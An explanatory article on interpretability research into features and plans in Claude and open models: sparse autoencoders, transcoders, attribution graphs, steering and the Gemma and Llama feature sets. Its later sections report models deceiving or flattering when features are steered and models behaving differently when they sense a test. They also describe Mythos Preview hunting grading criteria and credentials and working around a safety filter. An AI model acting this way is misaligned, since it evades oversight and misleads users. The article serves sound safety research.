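# Abstract, multilingual and planning structure inside large and small language models

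## How do researchers look for concepts and plans inside a language model?

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking one, appending it and repeating. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its predictions are good. Nobody programs the rules it uses to predict, so its inner steps are largely unknown even to its makers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps.

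Some researchers study whether anything inside a language model corresponds to ideas. For example, they ask whether some part of a model's internal activity stands for lying when it continues a story about a lie, whatever the wording or language. They also ask whether the rhyme word in the second line of a couplet is already present internally before the model begins that line. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published evidence in 2024 and 2025 that the answer for Claude is at least sometimes yes. Outsiders can use Claude but cannot inspect its parameters, so most other researchers work on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the open models they have examined are small. If the two bodies of work disagree, the cause may be model size, how a particular developer trained its models, or weaker research tools. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge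 of the tools.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Researchers call the list at each token position the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the token's original list and everything the layers have added so far. The list has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary.

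Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: an attention head working at the last word of a sentence takes a weighted mixture of what stands in the streams of earlier words and adds it to the stream of the last one. The weights are the attention pattern. Where a head takes information from and what it carries over are separate matters, and one of the tools below handles only the second. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position alone. It is a bank of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and, if the sum is high enough, adds something back. Writing x for the stream at one token, a layer does this:

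$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

### Why single neurons mislead

The obvious way to look for concepts, noting which texts activate each neuron, mostly fails for language models. Even in the one-layer, 512-neuron transformer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained for *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

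The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons, instead of its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training a tiny network to compress five inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all five inputs were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, in directions at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the inputs were rare, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped.

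Suppose a model has two numbers with which to represent three things, and gives them the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.6, 0.8) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). If only A is present, at strength 3, the activity is (3, 0). We can calculate how much of each thing is present by multiplying the activity by each direction, number by number, adding the products, and setting negative totals to zero. This gives 3 for A and 0 for B and C, which is correct. If A and B are both present at strength 3, the activity is (1.2, 2.4), and the same procedure gives 1.2 for each instead of 3. Representing three things with two numbers therefore works as long as they seldom occur together, which is true of most things a text can be about, such as Korean, tax law or a particular bridge.

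Superposition may not be the only reason neurons have mixed responses. Bricken's group also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still had mixed responses. The group explains this with the example of one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two contexts.

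### Features, and what makes one abstract

Researchers therefore look for directions, and they call what they find features. The term has no settled definition; Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered three without committing to one. In practice, a feature is a direction in the model's activity that is active for one recognisable thing, or a unit in an added network that represents such a direction.

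A feature may respond to something as narrow as a word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied an 18-layer model that Anthropic built for research and found three separate features for the word "digital", which differed in the capitalisation and context they responded to. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a broader feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active at the variable name "rihgt", a misspelling of "right", in a short Python program. It was active on the same bug in C and Scheme but inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not simply a feature for the misspelling. It also responded to division by zero, array overflow, and text added to a number. The code is wrong in all these cases, though they share no word or spelling.

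An abstract feature responds to an idea across different wordings, languages or media. To show that a feature is abstract, researchers need to change the surface while keeping the idea (Python to C), and also keep the surface while removing the idea (the typo in prose). A feature that has passed only the first test may be a loose detector of something else. The choice of layer also matters, because Ameisen's team found that features for particular input words are common in early layers and features that promote particular output words are common in late ones, with the more abstract features in between.

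### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds candidate directions without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a separate network that researchers train on recordings of a model's activity, leaving the model unchanged. It learns to rewrite each recorded list of numbers as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary.

The encoder comes first. For every dictionary entry i it computes a weighted sum of the recorded activity x, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The outcome is the entry's activation, f_i. Taken together the activations are the sparse code, sparse because nearly all of them are zero: in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The decoder then rebuilds the activity by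 adding up the dictionary directions d_i, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant b:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts encoder and decoder to make a two-part loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with λ setting the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of d_i because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the activations sparser.

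The three directions A, B and C from above can serve as a dictionary. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, b is zero, λ is 0.2, and the recorded activity is (3, 0.2). The encoder computes 3 for A, −1.64 for B and −1.96 for C, and sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (3, 0, 0). The decoder returns (3, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, the penalty is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.64. A code with 3.15 of A and 0.25 of B rebuilds (3, 0.2) exactly, but its penalty is 0.2 × 3.4 = 0.68, so the one-feature code has the lower loss. At λ = 0.1 both codes have a loss of 0.34, and below that the exact code has the lower loss. The leftover 0.2 might be noise or a faint trace of B, and λ determines which way the SAE treats it.

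The penalty also makes an SAE understate the activations of strong features. In the example, lowering A's activation from 3 to 2.9 reduces the loss to 0.63. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that flattens out as activation grows, so a very active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one.

The SAE's training loss doesn't measure meaning, so it is an empirical finding that the directions are usually intelligible. Templeton's team tested whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons. For 82% of the features in a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. People, or another language model, label each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. These labels can be wrong. For example, Ameisen's group took one feature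 to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is also much easier to check that a feature is active only on its concept than to check that it is active whenever the concept appears. SAEs are also incomplete. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and a dictionary can lack a concept simply because it is too small.

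### From features to steps

An SAE describes a state: what stands in the stream at one place. It gives no good account of how one state leads to the next, because the MLP's neurons lie between them and each neuron mixes many features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a different network for this purpose, on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse code and decoder as an SAE, but its target is different. It receives what goes into an MLP and has to produce what comes out:

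$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Once trained, a transcoder can stand in for the MLP. Its features were about as easy to interpret as an SAE's: in a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

The transcoder adds a simple rule for how features influence each other. An earlier feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation times a fixed weight, the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. With an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, the effect is 2. Only the activation depends on the prompt. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature on one prompt. Experiments on that prompt cannot show whether English surnames would do the same, but the fixed weights provide direct evidence about it.

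Ameisen and colleagues extended the transcoder to the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanations. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. But elsewhere in the ordinary transcoders' graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. If the model really works that way, the shorter explanation leaves out this interaction.

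Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. The largest one for the 18-layer model reproduced the original's most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy for each prompt. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between the outputs of the real MLPs and those of the transcoder features, and they fix the attention patterns to those from the real run. The copy then matches the model's activity exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from other nodes. An attribution graph is a diagram of those contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. The full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune them, typically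 cutting the number of nodes tenfold and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote "Austin". Another path runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

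Both corrections leave parts of the computation unexplained. An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, but Ameisen's team could not trace the origin of the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Frozen attention means that a graph includes the information a head moved but not why the head attended to those positions. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that seem to mark the correct option. Lindsey's group estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and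 the cases they published come from that quarter. These cases are good evidence that a mechanism exists in Claude, but poor evidence of how often it operates.

### Information that is present and information that is used

An attribution graph also describes the copy, which leaves open whether the real model works the same way. This question is part of a distinction made throughout the literature between information that is present in a model's activity and information that the model uses.

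A linear probe tests whether a concept is present in a model's activity. Researchers collect activity from many examples with known answers, such as true and false statements, and fit a simple classifier, a weighted sum with a threshold, to tell the two groups apart. Probes take little compute and work on any open model. A joint overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode lists honesty, places, times and the state of a game among the concepts probes have detected. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a successful probe may prove little about planning. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict tokens far ahead from its activity, even though the task involves no planning. An SAE feature that is active in the right places has the same weakness, since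 the SAE learns from the activity alone and could pick up a pattern that has no effect on the output.

To show that a model uses a representation, researchers change the model's internal activity while it runs and observe the effect. The simplest change is ablation, which removes part of that activity. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they set the feature to zero, the model predicted Arabic characters less accurately. Steering adds or amplifies activity instead. Templeton's team set the code-error feature to three times its highest natural value while Claude 3 Sonnet was processing a correct program, and the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they forced the feature far below zero on a program with a bug, the model gave the output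 that a correct program would have produced.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity in one run with the corresponding part from another run. For example, a researcher could run a model on the Dallas prompt and on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, copy the activity at one layer and one token from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, and check whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. If it does, that spot carries the information about the state. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with features. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with the Oakland prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento".

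These tests also have weaknesses. Steering often pushes activity well beyond the model's normal range, so it shows that a direction can drive the output but not that it normally does. Lindsey's group needed stronger injections when they swapped in something that was not a US state, which suggests that the foreign features fitted the circuit less well. Ablation stays closer to normal operation but can miss a mechanism that has a parallel route, like the Dallas shortcut. Hanna and Ameisen use both methods. They set candidate features to zero where a model succeeds, multiply them by five where it fails, and repeat the procedure on randomly chosen features for comparison. Claims about plans need this sort of evidence most, because a representation of a later word counts as a plan only if it affects what the model writes.

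### The sizes of the models

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, in billions (B). Most of the open-model evidence comes from four families.

| Family | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Llama 3 (versions 3 to 3.3, text models) | Meta | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B |

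Qwen3 also has two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with those of the other models. Comparisons within a family are the most informative because its members share much of their design and training. A 4B Qwen and a 9B Gemma differ in many ways besides size.

Tools for looking inside models are not available for every model size. Hanna and Ameisen had transcoders for Qwen3 models up to 14B, so they could study the 32B model only through its behaviour. Part of the reason is the compute needed to train transcoders. Ameisen's team estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours.

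The table omits Claude because Anthropic has not published parameter counts for Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku. Templeton's team write that they withheld Sonnet's for safety and competitive reasons. Anthropic calls Sonnet medium-sized and Haiku lightweight, but the two come from different generations, so those labels don't settle which is bigger. Ameisen and colleagues describe their research model as "small" and say it has 18 layers. We can therefore only rank these models by size, and the only clear ranking is that Haiku is larger than the 18-layer model. Haiku's features were in many cases richer, which Ameisen's team consider consistent with its greater capabilities. But the two models differed in at least two ways besides size. Haiku had been fine-tuned, meaning it had further training to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and the 18-layer model had not. Haiku's largest transcoder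 also had 30 million features, compared with 10 million for the 18-layer model.

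## Which abstract features have been found in Claude?

Anthropic's first SAE results came from the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues trained, a model much smaller than any Claude. They trained SAEs on the activity of its MLP neurons, focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features and studied four in detail: those for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences (long strings of the letters A, C, G and T) and base64, a format that encodes files as strings of letters and digits. A short program can recognise such text by its characters, so they could compare each feature with an automatic test. The correlation was 0.8 for the DNA feature, 0.74 for the Arabic one and 0.55 for the Hebrew one.

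Many of the other features responded to a type of text, such as HTML, or to one word within a type of text. In one larger dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. The feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next. Another feature makes "19" more likely to follow "COVID-".

The Arabic-script feature is also active on Farsi and Urdu, but only because they use the same alphabet. An abstract feature would respond to the meaning of the text, whatever the script. This feature may follow the script partly because the model has only one layer, so the MLP's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token. Bricken's group point out that every feature they found can be interpreted as making certain tokens more likely. In deeper models, abstract features are most common in the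 middle layers, which a one-layer model lacks.

The features reflect something about the model, not only its training text. When the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, they got many features for single words and others they could not interpret. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start. Its SAE had an Arabic-script feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic-script feature.

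### The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published the first such results for a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract features there and partly because they thought a model might spread one feature over several layers, whose contributions add up in the residual stream. The SAEs' training data included no images and none of the user-and-assistant conversations on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude.

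The larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, meaning features that were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was about 2% in the 1-million dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. The larger dictionaries also had more specific features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries covered more concepts, although even the largest lacked many rare ones.

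Templeton's team checked their labels in two ways, first by testing whether a feature's concept is present when the feature is active. For each of four features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and transit infrastructure, they had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model of the same generation, rate about 1,000 activating passages. Opus scored how well each passage fitted the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly fitted its label well, and those that activated it weakly fitted less well. The transit feature, for example, was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts.

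The researchers also checked features by steering. They split the activity at each token into the part that the SAE reconstructs and the leftover error. They then set one feature in the reconstruction to a fixed value, left the error unchanged, and let the model continue from there. They give the value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10×, Claude described itself as the bridge. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range. The team suspect this is because related features are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. Values around 100× usually made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

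### Evidence that the features are abstract

The clearest evidence that a feature works across languages comes from the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Templeton's team gave Claude the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The bridge's Chinese name shares no characters with its English name, so the feature cannot be responding to spelling. The feature is abstract in that it works across languages, but it represents one particular object rather than a very abstract idea.

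Features generalized less well across programming languages. Features for elements of Python code were partly active on Java, which is similar, but not on Haskell, which is very different. The code-error feature was the only concrete example the team had found of a code feature that spans many languages.

The same features also respond to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The researchers showed Claude a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge and excluded features that were also active on a photo of Taylor Swift, because some features are strongly active on almost any image. The most active remaining feature was the one for the bridge, followed by features for San Francisco and for landmarks.

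Some features activate on both concrete examples of an idea and general discussion of it. The unsafe-code feature activates on code with a security flaw, on prose about security flaws, and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature activates on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

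A feature can also represent something the text leaves unstated. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". A feature for sadness and grief was active on those last words, before any word for sadness had appeared. When the team set it to zero, "sad" became less likely relative to "happy" as the next word. In another test, a feature for addition was active on the name of a function that adds two numbers but not on the name of one that multiplies them. It was also active on a function that only called an adding function. With this feature at 5×, Claude said that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3, and explained that the function returns the sum.

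The researchers selected all of these examples, most of them by searching with prompts about a chosen topic. The examples show that such features exist in Claude 3 Sonnet, but not what share of the millions of features are this abstract.

### Features for bad code, flattery and deception

Templeton and colleagues looked for features related to ways a model could do harm. They searched mainly with prompts about a topic, often with contrasting prompts to rule out features for irrelevant details. They found the unsafe-code feature by training a classifier on feature activity to separate secure from insecure programs.

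When the researchers held the code-error feature far below zero on a program with a bug and added a prompt for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the program without the bug. This result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. The researchers suspect that Claude has many other features for errors in code.

Researchers tested the unsafe-code feature on a small C program that copies a piece of text. C marks the end of a text with an extra byte, so the program must reserve one byte more than the number of characters. Without steering, Claude reserved the extra byte and released the memory afterwards. With the feature at 5×, it never released the memory and left out the extra byte, so the copy ran past the end of the reserved memory. This is a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. When the researchers boosted the backdoor feature, Claude wrote code that opened a network port and sent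 the user's input to it, and named a variable "socket_backdoor".

The sycophantic-praise feature is active on extravagant flattery, such as a toast to the Emperor Nero. In a test prompt, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying is old and well known. With the feature set to 5×, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius. It also no longer mentioned that the saying was old, so the feature changed the content of the answer as well as its tone.

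The team also found features for manipulation, secrecy, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and betraying someone after winning their trust. An appendix lists about 90 features relevant to safety, with ten under deception and social manipulation and seven under power-seeking, including world domination and the desire to seize power. Claude wrote most of the labels, and they vary in how well they fit these headings. For example, one of the ten features under deception and social manipulation is for text that expresses an opinion.

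To show that such features affect behaviour, the researchers set the secrecy feature to 5× and gave Claude a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning before it answers. In the scratchpad, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

In another experiment, the researchers reduced deception. When a user told Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which was impossible because the word was still in the conversation. Just before this false answer, a feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised it to 2×, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The experiment used a single prompt, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

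The team steered several other features in the same way:

| Feature | Active on | Setting | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in professions | Text about how many men and women do a job | 5× | Said a sentence about a nurse would typically continue with "she" or "her"; its usual examples mix "she" and "he" |
| Hatred and slurs | Hateful language | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
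| Scam emails | Text of scam and spam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email where it normally refuses |
| Speakers and assistants | Dialogue, including text about assistants | −2× | Called itself a person when asked who it was |

Steering with features worked better than a simpler method in a small comparison. The researchers took seven features they had found using one or two example texts. For each feature, they used similar examples to compute a steering direction, subtracting the model's activity on texts without the concept from its activity on texts with it. This direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature changed the output usefully. The researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand, and they note that the simpler method might do as well with more examples.

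### Representing deception and deceiving

Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model that predicts human writing should be expected to represent betrayal and flattery, because its training text is full of both. The texts that most strongly activate the betrayal feature are about people and companies, not Claude's own intentions. One describes a buyer who changes the terms once a takeover is complete, and another describes a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession.

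The steering results don't show whether the secrecy feature ever causes deception without intervention, because the researchers had to force it to five times its natural maximum. To find out, they would have to record which features are active while the model writes its own answers, especially when it misbehaves. Templeton's team called this the more interesting question, and Anthropic has since begun to answer it for newer models.

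The paper also covers only one model, so it does not measure whether abstract features increase with model size. Comparing it with the study of the one-layer transformer, whose described features were mostly about scripts, formats and words in context, does not isolate the effect of size, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Sonnet has many layers and had been fine-tuned, and its dictionaries had up to 34 million features, compared with 4,096 in the dictionary that Bricken's group examined most closely. Bricken's group studied MLP neurons, while Templeton's team studied the residual stream. Bricken's group also chose its four main examples because they were easy to test, while Templeton's team looked for complex ideas.

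### Features in newer Claude models

Anthropic's 2025 safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that training can strengthen an abstract feature while the model's size stays the same, so a feature that is stronger in one model than in another may reflect a difference in training. The AI news publication Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were active when the model read a set of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model remarked much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on representing the situation as a test.

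In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without using an SAE. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce irrelevant influences, they also removed the main patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors.

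The emotion vectors respond more to a text's meaning than to its wording. In one test, a message described a user who had taken Tylenol (a painkiller) for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They offered it pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read half of the activities raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player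 212 points ahead of an opponent wins about 77% of the time, and a player 303 points behind wins about 15%.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors affect how often the model flatters users, attempts blackmail in test scenarios, and cheats on tasks to get a better score. They call these patterns functional emotions and stress that the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

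Anthropic has also used features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training. The model's safety report, *System Card* (2026), describes how researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating. They periodically sampled records of the model's training tasks and flagged any in which one of these features reached the top 1% of its range on a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged records into groups and removed those in which Mythos Preview was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

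In one flagged case, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without the tool it needed to delete some files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing so. These cases go further than the results for Claude 3 Sonnet because the features were active during the model's own actions, without anyone steering it.

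It is still hard to say what the activity means. In another case, a safety filter stopped an early version of the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. The model then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and breaking rules were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these. However, Anthropic also used a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, and its descriptions suggested that the model was treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the fact that the model was getting round a check, not a judgement that this was wrong. In its later assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5, however, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive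 while it carries them out.

Steering also gave less simple results in Mythos Preview than in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys it had not been given. When Anthropic replayed the session while boosting a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less, often because it declared the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but then the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other scenarios, a moderate boost made the bad behaviour more common and a strong boost made it rarer.

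Anthropic suggests that such a feature represents both an action and a negative view of it, and that the negative view dominates at high steering strength. As support, it notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all negative and agitated, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". The similarity was low, however, at 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, boosting the unsafe-code feature led to a program with a security flaw and no refusal. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the measures of steering strength, which all differed between the two experiments. Whatever the cause, a label such as "unsafe code", based on the texts that activate a feature, is not enough to predict what boosting the feature will do.

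## What do the published feature sets for open models of up to 70 billion parameters contain?

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so many researchers who look for abstract features in open models use published dictionaries. What they can find depends on which model and layers the publisher chose, whether the model was the base version (the plain text predictor) or the chat-tuned one, how many features the SAE has and what text it was trained on. Many of these dictionaries are on Neuronpedia, an open-source website where visitors can search for a feature, read the texts that activate it and, for some models, use it to steer the model.

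### Google DeepMind's sets for Gemma

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set for the Gemma 2 models, in July 2024. It has SAEs for every layer of the 2B and 9B models and for a few layers of the 27B model. Most are for the base models, but Neuronpedia also has feature pages for three layers of the chat-tuned 9B model, whose dictionaries have about 16,000 or 131,000 features. Google's PAIR research group mapped one dictionary of 16,384 features and found that many concerned programming, probably because the training text contained a lot of code.

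Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, with SAEs for every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat-tuned versions (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Each layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 260,000 features. Four depths in each model also have residual-stream SAEs with up to 1 million features. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in its announcement that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters.

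These SAEs use a different sparsity penalty from the one described earlier. Each feature has its own threshold, and the encoder sets any activation below it to zero. The penalty then counts the active features instead of adding up their activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. In the earlier example, with recorded activity (3, 0.2) and λ = 0.2, the code with only A active at 3 now has a loss of 0.24. Lowering A to 2.9 raises the loss to 0.25, whereas it reduced the loss under the old penalty, so training no longer pushes the SAE to understate strong features. In practice the team steered the number of active features per token towards a target, such as 10 or 100.

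They also used Matryoshka training, which matters for abstract features because larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, as happened with the San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Matryoshka training makes the SAE rebuild the activity from a small group of its features alone, then from larger groups that include the small one. This encourages it to keep general features in the small group. McDougall's team still list it as an open question whether this solves the splitting problem.

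For the chat-tuned models, the researchers took the base model's SAEs and trained them further on the chat-tuned model's own answers to users' prompts. Starting from the base model's SAEs makes it easier to compare a feature before and after chat tuning. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs, by contrast, were not trained on conversations.

The release includes transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, but cross-layer transcoders for only the 270M and 1B models. Cross-layer transcoders are the tool closest to the one Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer transcoder connects each layer to all later ones, so its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, researchers have to build attribution graphs from ordinary transcoders, which need more features to explain the same share of an output.

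McDougall and colleagues used a language model to score how interpretable the features are. It reads some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, writes an explanation, and then uses the explanation to sort further texts into the same two groups. They show scores only for the 1B base model, where rarely active features scored slightly higher than frequently active ones. The scores therefore don't show whether features become easier to interpret, or more abstract, in larger models. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

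### Llama Scope and Goodfire's dictionaries

The two main feature sets for Meta's Llama models, which researchers sometimes confuse, come from different groups. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, consists of 256 SAEs that cover every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. It does not cover any larger Llama model. The dictionary for the 70B model comes from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, and Neuronpedia lists it separately.

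Llama Scope's SAEs leave a lot of the model's activity unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained when tested at three layers on a standard collection of text, with about 30 to 35 features active per token. The SAEs with four times as many features reduced this share by only five to seven percentage points. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs left up to 35% unexplained, though with up to 300 features active per token and on different text. The unexplained part is missing from the dictionary, so a search by label cannot find what it contains.

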